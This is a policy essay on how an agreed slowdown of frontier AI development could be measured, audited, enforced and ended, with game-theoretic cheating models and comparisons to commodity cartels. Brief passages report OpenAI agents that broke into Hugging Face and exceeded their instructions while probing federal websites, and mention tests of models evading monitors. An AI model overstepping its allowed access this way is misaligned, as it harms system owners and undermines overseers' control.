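Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure eight days before Altman and Brockman endorsed it. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also reports OpenAI's own results, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

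Perplexity stays useful for longer than a test does, and it can reveal a change of pace. In OpenAI's data on 13 models, the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss in the formula above, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's way of measuring, which used a small sample of its own computer code as the test text, might explain part of this pattern.

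The same data also show that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI made most of that progress after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly.

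Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on loss alone. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal reports these figures:

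| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Losses cannot be compared between the two companies, because each uses its own test text and units.

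Kaplan also warned that a cap on loss could push developers toward smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He proposed three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had never proposed relying on perplexity alone, so the two disagree less than they appear to.

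In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. A perplexity cap would therefore have cut the rate of progress by about half, though allowing for statistical error, the cut could be from 25 to 65 per cent.

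Ivanov cautions that this may not hold for the leading companies' private models. It could also overstate the effect of a real cap, because developers would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favor a cap as a start. They think an outside body could easily prepare a common test text, which would solve the problem of comparing companies. But a company might be able to make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable, so auditors would have to understand the training methods well enough to notice.

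### How much research AI does

The leading developers fear recursive self-improvement most, so they might limit how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic's figure for its own code, more than 80 per cent written by Claude, is one way to measure this. It is a poor guide to speed. If AI takes over tasks that once filled a share s of researchers' time and does them f times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

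1/(1 − s + s/f).

With s at 0.8, research goes 1.7 times as fast if AI doubles the speed of those tasks and 3.6 times as fast if it does them ten times faster. A company could report the same 80 per cent in both cases. The measure also misses any progress that people make on their own.

With a waiting period, auditors don't need to measure AI's contribution. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, they mainly need to know when training ended and whether anyone used the model for research during the next two weeks. The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. Auditors would still have to decide which uses count as research, especially if the rule allowed staff to test the model for safety during the wait.

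### Who could check, and with what

These measures are of little use unless someone outside the company can confirm them. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are the most developed option, and he considers them the key to verifying any slowdown. A team from an organization such as METR would report incidents and examine both the company's training process and its finished models. It could also run a common perplexity test, read the compute logs and confirm when a training run ended. But it would have difficulty discovering work that the company had moved elsewhere and left out of its records.

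Inspectors could look for prohibited training in data centers by counting the chips and reading the electricity meters. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including power for its server and cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which an electricity supplier would be unlikely to miss. But 10,000 chips draw only 14 megawatts, and many ordinary data centers use that much. A meter shows only that chips are busy, so inspectors would need the company's logs to learn whether the chips were training a model or answering customers. The White House Accord gives no one the right to make these inspections.

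Records from other companies could help fill this gap, as pipeline and refinery records helped Texas trace hot oil. Chip makers know how many chips they shipped and to whom, and cloud companies measure their customers' use for billing. An auditor could compare these figures with a developer's own report. The companies already keep these records for business reasons but have no duty to share them. The records would be weakest where chips had changed hands several times or a developer had rented compute through another company. Dean and Larsen count the use of outside compute among their biggest worries.

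Features built into chips could make the records harder to falsify. Some AI chips can already prove cryptographically that they are running approved software, a feature chip makers introduced to protect customers' data in rented data centers. Researchers have proposed chips that also confirm their location or keep a tamper-resistant record of how much training they have done. Such a record would need new hardware or separate monitoring devices, and it would have to withstand tampering by well-funded owners. A slowdown that began in 2027 would largely have to do without it.

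Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology, and SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with staff and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies use their compute, provided the penalties were sufficiently harsh. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. Whistleblowing will therefore become less reliable if AI takes over so much research that only a few people need to know what a company is building.

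Together, these methods could probably expose a large violation by a developer that had agreed to open its records. They are much less likely to catch a small one, and most are not yet in place. Auditors could begin by checking waiting periods and compute reports, mainly using records that companies already have or could soon create.

### When the cheat keeps its lead

In most cartels, a member stops benefiting from cheating once it is caught. For example, once other oil producers respond to a member that exceeded its quota, the extra barrels it has already sold give it no advantage in later months. But an AI developer that cheats by training a better model keeps the model and whatever its researchers learned, even after it is caught.

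In the four-firm market, a cheat earned D, or 625, in each period until the others responded, and then N, or 256, once they all competed. Suppose instead that its lead is worth enough to give it a profit of L in every period after the others respond. Compliance is then at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − L).

If L is 380, the right-hand side is 225/245, or 0.92, compared with 0.61 when the cheat keeps no lead. With a detection lag of four periods, δ itself must be at least 0.98, so interest and the risk that the agreement will end could total little more than 2 per cent a period. If L reaches 400, a cheat earns as much after the others respond as it would have by complying. The right-hand side then equals 1, and no firm is patient enough to comply, however quickly the others respond.

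A lead that fades is less of a problem. If the cheat earns L for m periods after the others respond and N after that, it will comply when

δ^k(D − L) + δ^(k+m)(L − N) ≥ D − C.

With a one-period detection lag and L at 380, the required δ depends on how long the lead lasts:

| Duration of the lead after the others respond | Required δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| 4 periods | 0.78 |
| 12 periods | 0.85 |
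| Permanent | 0.92 |

The agreement can survive even a very profitable lead if the lead is short. If L is 450, which is more than a complying firm earns, and the lead lasts four periods, the agreement holds when δ is at least about 0.84.

Leads among the top developers have often been short. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 140 on Kaplan's figures, compared with 142.5 for o1. At Epoch's estimated rate of progress, that remaining difference amounts to about two months. But Anthropic was working as fast as it could, whereas developers that had kept to a slowdown would first have to restart.

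A cheater's rivals might still catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a perplexity cap, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in large training runs. A company that broke the agreement could apply all these methods at once and jump ahead, which raises D. But its rivals would have unused discoveries of their own, so they could also advance quickly once they responded, which reduces L. The same applies to a limit on compute, because companies that had moved chips from research to customers could move them back.

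Recursive self-improvement could make a lead last much longer. If the cheat's new model makes its researchers twice as productive, they may build the next model before anyone else has matched the first. Past leads are therefore a weak guide to how long future ones would last, and cheating is most dangerous under recursive self-improvement, which the slowdown is meant to prevent.

### Penalties that remove the gain

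A fine could in principle cancel even a permanent lead, but it would have to be large. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and L is 500. If the others respond after one period, the cheat must then pay a fine of 1,250, about three periods' profit from complying. If they respond after four periods, the fine must be about 2,180. Both figures assume that the cheat is certain to be caught, and the fines would have to be larger if it had an even chance of never being caught. A company that expected its lead to make it dominant might still be willing to pay the fine.

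A regulator could act more directly by forbidding the developer to sell the model or use it in research until the others had built something equally good. That would bring L down toward 256, and the required δ back toward 0.61. The American government has shown it can keep a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Stopping a company from using a model internally is harder and would require evaluators on the premises. Even with a ban on both, the developer's researchers would still remember what had worked.

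Forcing the cheat to share its methods with the other developers would also remove its lead, but everyone would then have the capability that the agreement was supposed to delay. A better addition might be to make the cheat wait longer than the others before its next large training run, much as OPEC+ asks members to make up for past overproduction. A regulator could enforce this wait by ordering chip makers and cloud companies not to supply the developer until it ends. The developer could not then simply decide to break its promise, as OPEC+ members can.

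## AI developers who would not be bound

A regulator can punish a developer for breaking an agreement only if the developer joined it. Dutch rubber growers and Brazilian tin mines were outside the agreements in their industries, and they replaced much of the output that members held back. Chinese laboratories could do the same in an AI slowdown, as could developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), American companies that decline to join, and government programs.

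### How far the outsiders trail

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a coding test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had previously taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

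But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at cybersecurity tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that he suspected Moonshot had tuned the model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Such tuning could explain the difference, since developers could not have practiced on the private tests.

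Estimates of the lag in months also depend on which models and tests the researchers choose. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the Epoch index to compare all the leading open-weight models with closed ones. *On Kimi K3* gives Mowshowitz's personal estimate for that model.

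| Estimate | Date | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | Since 2023 | Index of many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Government evaluations | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | Index of many tests | 4 months on average |
| Mowshowitz, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Personal judgment | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

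Some reports give the AI gap between China and the US as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These figures compare performance, not time, and a few points can represent many months of work when two models are both near a test's maximum score.

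The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on copying. All these estimates leave out unreleased models. American laboratories use some of their strongest systems only internally, so their research lead is probably longer than their product lead.

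### Open weights, Meta and the military

Once an open-weight model is available to download, members of a slowdown can delay only the capabilities that go beyond it. Customs officers cannot turn away a download as they turned away unstamped coffee. But users still need hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. If each takes up one byte, running the model would require at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece.

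Several American companies support open weights. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Four days later, on 28 July, Mark Zuckerberg argued that making powerful AI widely available would prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future. That view fits poorly with a slowdown run by a few leading developers. But Congress could compel Meta to take part because it is an American company, a power Congress doesn't have over the Chinese developer Moonshot.

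Governments could also continue developing AI through their own programs. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. As long as armed forces buy from commercial laboratories, a commercial slowdown would slow them too. A secret government laboratory would not be affected, and no public test shows how far such a laboratory trails the commercial ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from convincing rivals that it is holding back, because a rival that feared American dominance might start a preventive war.

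### How long a lead lasts

Suppose an outsider trails the members by g months, and the members slow to a fraction s of the outsider's pace. The outsider gains 1 − s months on them every month, so it draws level after

g/(1 − s) months.

A six-month lead therefore lasts a year if the members work at half the outsider's pace.

| Initial lead | Members at 25% of the outsider's pace | At 50% | At 75% |
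|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time for safety work. If both sides would normally advance at the same speed, the delay equals the members' original lead, whatever pace they choose. With a six-month lead, members working at half pace make six months' progress in the 12 months before outsiders catch up. At three-quarters pace, they make 18 months' progress in 24 months. Either way, they end up six months behind schedule. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which is more than most of the estimates above would allow.

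### When followers slow down too

The calculation treats the outsider's pace as independent of the members', although followers learn from leaders' published research and from their models' answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what the laboratories get from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation of American models.

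If a share c of the outsider's progress comes from following the members, that share slows when they do. The outsider then needs

g/[(1 − c)(1 − s)] months.

If c is one half, a six-month lead at half pace lasts two years instead of one, and the delay doubles to 12 months. The AI Futures Project expects this kind of effect because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. The effect would take time to appear, since followers would still have the leaders' recent work to absorb.

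Nobody has measured c well, but it can be roughly estimated. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, enough for research to go about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate the gap should widen by nearly six months a year, yet it has mostly stayed under a year since 2023. Chinese laboratories would have kept up if nearly half of their progress came from following American ones. They may also use compute more efficiently, as Epoch AI describes DeepSeek doing, in which case c is lower.

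A full pause would be harder to protect than a slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. If an outsider's compute doubles every year, work that would have taken 12 months at the start of the pause takes six months a year later and three months a year after that.

Better training methods would also let in new competitors. If methods improve enough to cut the compute needed by two thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $110 million in two years and $37 million in three. Many more companies could afford that, and they could rent chips in much less time than the six years rubber growers had to wait for new trees to mature. A fixed ceiling on capability is especially vulnerable because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. A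 slowdown might reduce this problem if its members discovered or published fewer new methods.

### Chips and copying

Control over chips is the members' strongest means of holding outsiders back. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from tighter controls, but the supply chain does have few alternative suppliers. Nvidia designs many of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced ones. Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

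American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but some reach China anyway. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

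Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, notes that within a year of tighter controls the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. He concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". But a phone chip is weak evidence that China can make AI chips in large numbers, and executives at Chinese laboratories still complain of scarce compute. The controls seem to slow China without stopping it, and may become less effective as its factories improve.

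Members could use the same chokepoint against American companies that refuse to join. A law could forbid chip makers from supplying any large developer that had not accepted the limits. The developer would keep the chips it already had but would find it harder to expand.

Outsiders can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Developers can close such accounts and share warnings about them, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against the practice. A slowdown works better if its members also block copying. Suppose an outsider is advancing as fast as the members, and half of its progress comes from copying them. If the members stop all the copying, the outsider's pace halves, and they can slow to half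 speed themselves and keep their lead indefinitely.

### Whether democracies can afford to slow down

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China because its main advantage is compute. He estimates that it has nine times as much as China. On his figures for individual laboratories, an American developer could cut its research compute by about 70 per cent and still do research as fast as its Chinese counterpart. Dean and Larsen's proposed cap goes slightly further. It would reduce the share of compute used for capabilities research from 64 per cent to 15 per cent, a cut of 77 per cent.

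He adds that careless speed has itself delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, and a lead is worth little if a spy can quickly copy the models. Companies could use the compute they moved out of research to serve customers or the military.

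Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the opposite view, arguing that the lead is short and that China has no obligation to wait while American companies use it up. Parrack himself considers the possibility that China will pool its laboratories' compute while the United States cannot, a difference that American antitrust law makes plausible. His argument also depends on the compute advantage lasting, so it would be undermined if the export controls failed.

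Part of the disagreement is over how much a lead in models matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following closely in models while trying to win in applications. If that is China's plan, neither a modest American slowdown nor a large lead in models would decide the race.

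The present lead seems long enough to allow a delay of several months. A delay of one or two years would require a longer lead, followers that depend heavily on American work, or China's participation. Anthropic estimated in May that tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as much extra time as Amodei wanted in September.

### Terms a follower might accept

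China has not committed to a slowdown. China and the United States both voiced concern about AI's risks in September while their companies kept competing, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). That month the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this and wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls.

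Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten restrictions, which they call throttling, to obtain a mutual agreement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple game to show when each country would join an agreement. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a disaster is worth nothing. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.2 from racing, so it refuses the agreement. If the race carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, the leader expects 0.96 and prefers to join. The follower expects 0.24 from that race, so it gains even more from an equal agreement. But if the agreement kept it in second place and was worth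 only 0.2, it would rather race.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that each laboratory delay its next major release by two weeks, the one after by four, and so on up to a limit such as 12 weeks. Over six releases, the delays would total 42 weeks. The post argues that a Chinese laboratory already months behind would give up little by waiting a few more weeks. However, equal delays would leave that laboratory just as far behind, and they would not restrict research on unreleased models.

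A capability threshold would give a follower a chance to catch up, but the leader would have less reason to accept one unless it cared more about the risk of disaster than about staying ahead.

Members could also offer China access to compute as a reward for joining. If they sold it chips, China would keep them even if it later left the agreement. Renting it time in data centers outside China would be safer, since the members could end the access.

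## How a slowdown would bear sudden changes in demand, and how it would end

Even if every capable developer joined a slowdown, it would have to survive booms and slumps in the AI business, along with shocks that oil and coffee producers seldom faced. Its members would also need a way to end it without releasing all the delayed progress at once.

### Growth and chip shortages

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). More than half of it came in the third quarter.

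In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a boom tempts firms to cheat because they expect it to pass. Steady growth has the opposite effect, because a cheat also gives up larger profits later. If every profit in the four-firm market grows by a fraction g each period, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

[δ(1 + g)]^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With growth of 10 per cent a period and a one-period detection lag, the required δ falls from 0.61 to 0.55. Growth that developers expect to continue therefore helps hold an agreement together. A surge they expect to fade is more dangerous to the agreement, especially if customers are choosing a supplier they will keep for years.

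A shortage of chips also limits what a cheat can gain. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service in September because demand for its latest model had strained its computing capacity. A company in that position cannot serve many of the customers it might win from its rivals. In the four-firm boom described earlier, a cheat sold 37.5 units and gained 506. If it could make only 20 units, it would gain 200.

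Training AI models and serving customers require the same scarce chips. A boom in demand therefore also makes a slowdown cheaper, because companies can earn money immediately from chips they move out of research. The shortage may not last. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months.

### Fixed costs in a slump

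Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, which is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that contractual conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the total, and that some payments run until 2045. The remaining $682 billion equals about ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments for compute.

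If demand fell, Anthropic would still owe most of this money. Manufacturers with idle factories cut their prices to sell more, and AI developers could do the same without breaking a slowdown, because the slowdown would limit research, not sales. But a price war would remove the extra profit on existing models that might have made the slowdown worth joining. Each developer would then want a better model to win customers back, and it could train one cheaply on idle chips it had already paid for. A fall in demand is therefore probably a greater threat to a limit on research than a rise.

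Heavy debts also lead a company to give less weight to future profits. In the earlier example, where a cheat gained a permanent lead worth 380 a period, firms complied only if δ was at least 0.92. A 10 per cent chance of going bankrupt each period would by itself keep δ at 0.90 or less, too low for them to comply. A very deep slump might slow research anyway, since investors would stop paying for larger training runs.

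If share prices fell during a slowdown, governments would also come under pressure. Politicians might blame the limits and lift them, whether or not the limits had caused the fall. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

### Shocks from outside the market

A research breakthrough that one developer keeps secret weakens an agreement because that developer, like the low-cost firm in the earlier example, then prefers open competition to an equal quota. If everyone learns the new method, no member gains an edge over the others, but outsiders can reach the agreed ceiling more cheaply.

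A serious accident usually strengthens the agreement for a while, because it raises members' estimates of the danger and makes it harder for any of them to defend going faster. The effect may be weaker if rivals can blame the accident on one company's carelessness.

A military emergency would probably weaken a slowdown. A government at war would have more power over developers but would likely use it to speed them up. Even in peacetime, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). That week he had also agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, so rivalry does not rule out some cooperation.

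A change of government could strengthen or weaken the slowdown, depending on the new leaders and the legal basis of the limits. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes how officials only asked OpenAI to stagger its June release, and a later administration could drop such a request without consulting Congress. If members saw an even chance before an election that the limits would end next period, δ could be no higher than 0.5, and the four firms would start cheating before the vote. A law would be harder to reverse, though a court could still strike it down.

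### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's experience is the best evidence of how an accident affects one developer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company froze some research projects and restarted them one at a time under tighter controls. It then found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By 8 August it had paused some work on Astra and delayed the model's wider release (The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026)).

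Ten days later Altman said that Astra's training had been on hold for more than two weeks. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reported that the company's largest training run was also waiting for new safety rules and that executives would not estimate the delay. Altman denied that a single event had caused the pause. He said that AI was improving faster than researchers had expected and that several findings showed models not behaving as their developers intended.

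By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had "additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. On 28 September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's safety chief said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz.

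OpenAI made these decisions without any promise that its rivals would stop too. Some observers doubted its motives. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) listed several cynical explanations: that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out, were cutting costs before selling shares, or had run out of compute. The shortage that Siddiqui reported came after Astra's launch, so it does little to explain the earlier pauses.

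A company that only wanted to save compute would also have had little reason to add monitoring with an overhead of about 20 per cent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research, it would use as much compute in a year as a two-month pause would save. Lasting safeguards may therefore slow a developer more than a short pause does.

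### Capacity stored during a pause

Chips and ideas accumulate while limits hold developers back, and developers may use them all at once when the limits end. Researchers call this stored capacity an overhang. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* explains why an overhang could make a short pause useless or even harmful. Safety research is most valuable when models are close to a dangerous level, because researchers can then study abilities much like the ones they fear. A pause that ends before models get that close adds no time for this research, and a rush afterwards could shorten the time available.

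Suppose that developers pause for T months and later recover a fraction b of the lost progress over r months. While they catch up, they move at

1 + bT/r

times their normal pace. If they pause for six months and recover half of the loss in the next three, they move at twice their normal pace. Dangerous capabilities arrive three months later than they otherwise would have. But if the most valuable period for safety research would normally have lasted three months, and it falls within the rush, it now lasts six weeks.

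The stored capacity could be large. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better methods make a given amount of training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. If the chips available for one training run also grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chip sales, the first run after a six-month pause could use about three times as much effective compute as the last run before it, and almost nine times as much after a year's pause. These figures are probably too high, because researchers improve their methods more slowly when they cannot test them on large models.

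No one knows how much of the lost progress developers would recover. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes, in which developers either return to where they would have been or resume at their old rate, and places the truth somewhere between them. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, and they use revenue from their models to pay for further research and the models themselves to speed it up. A pause interrupts all of this, so a full recovery is unlikely. Developers would also rush to catch up only if the limits ended suddenly or failed.

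How long a pause delays dangerous capabilities depends heavily on what is paused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's recent steps. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. On that estimate, developers recover about 94 per cent of the delay. Waiting 14 days before using each new model in research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The waiting periods cause longer delays in his model because they slow the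 research that produces new ideas, whereas ideas continue to accumulate during the six-week delay.

### Gradual limits and caps on compute

Letting the limit rise slowly could reduce the overhang, though capabilities would keep growing in the meantime. If the compute available for training grows 2.5-fold in a year and developers may use none of the increase, they can expand their largest run by a factor of 2.5 when the limit ends. If the limit rises by 50 per cent during the year, they can expand the run by a factor of only 1.7.

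Another is to limit all the compute used for research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* notes that final training runs use only about a tenth of that compute, so a cap on their size leaves developers free to improve their methods with the rest. The essay recommends a cap on total research compute, a tax on research below the cap, and a separate limit on training runs as a backstop. Developers can pay the tax when research becomes valuable enough, which relieves some of the pressure but also means the tax restrains them less over time.

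A cap on research slows the accumulation of ideas but not of chips. When the agreement ends, developers could move chips from serving customers back to research. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder" and warns that a long international agreement could end in very rapid progress. Contracts that promised the chips to customers for several years would slow the switch. Limits on buying new chips would also slow it, but they would restrict ordinary use of AI as well.

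### How the restraint could end

The members could set a date for the limits to end, tie them to a measurement, review them regularly, or keep them until developers meet safety conditions. Each rule could end the limits too early or keep them too long.

| Rule | How it could end too early | How it could last too long |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The date arrives before safeguards are ready | Members keep renewing it |
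| Automatic trigger | A misleading measurement lifts the limits | The trigger never goes off |
| Periodic renegotiation | One important member refuses to renew | Members that benefit block any change |
| Safety conditions | Auditors approve a dangerous model | No developer can prove that its model is safe |

A known end date gives participants a reason to prepare for it. Rubber growers stored their crop before restrictions ended in November 1928, and AI developers could likewise assemble chips and data for large training runs on the first permitted day. Developers would also have little reason to comply in the final months, when the others could no longer respond to a violation. Raising the limit in small monthly steps would leave no single day to prepare for. Restrictions can also continue past a fixed end date, as the European Community's steel quotas did through repeated renewals.

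A trigger could respond to foreign competition. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States tighten its limits if China adopts similar ones and relax them if China speeds up. But estimates of China's lag already differ by several months, so a rule that lifted the limits when the lag fell to three months might be triggered by a measurement error. The rule should also specify how the limits return. Members of the coffee agreement took 20 months to restore the quotas they suspended in 1986.

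Regular reviews allow for judgment, which *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) considers the main attraction of pacing. Governments could permit faster progress when they were comfortable with security and slow it when institutions fell behind. A review's outcome depends heavily on what happens if members disagree. If the limits lapse by default, any member whose consent is necessary can end them. If they continue, the leading companies could use them to hold back challengers indefinitely. Amodei's proposed law avoids some of the bargaining between members by letting a government agency lengthen the waiting period.

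Safety conditions fit the purpose of a slowdown best, but *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that no one yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve weak arguments. Stopping only when a model looks dangerous could be too late, and a developer's methods could be stolen even if it never released the model. Westover would rather limit research now while experts develop better ways to assess risk. He accepts that strict conditions could hold developers back so long that an adversary overtakes them.

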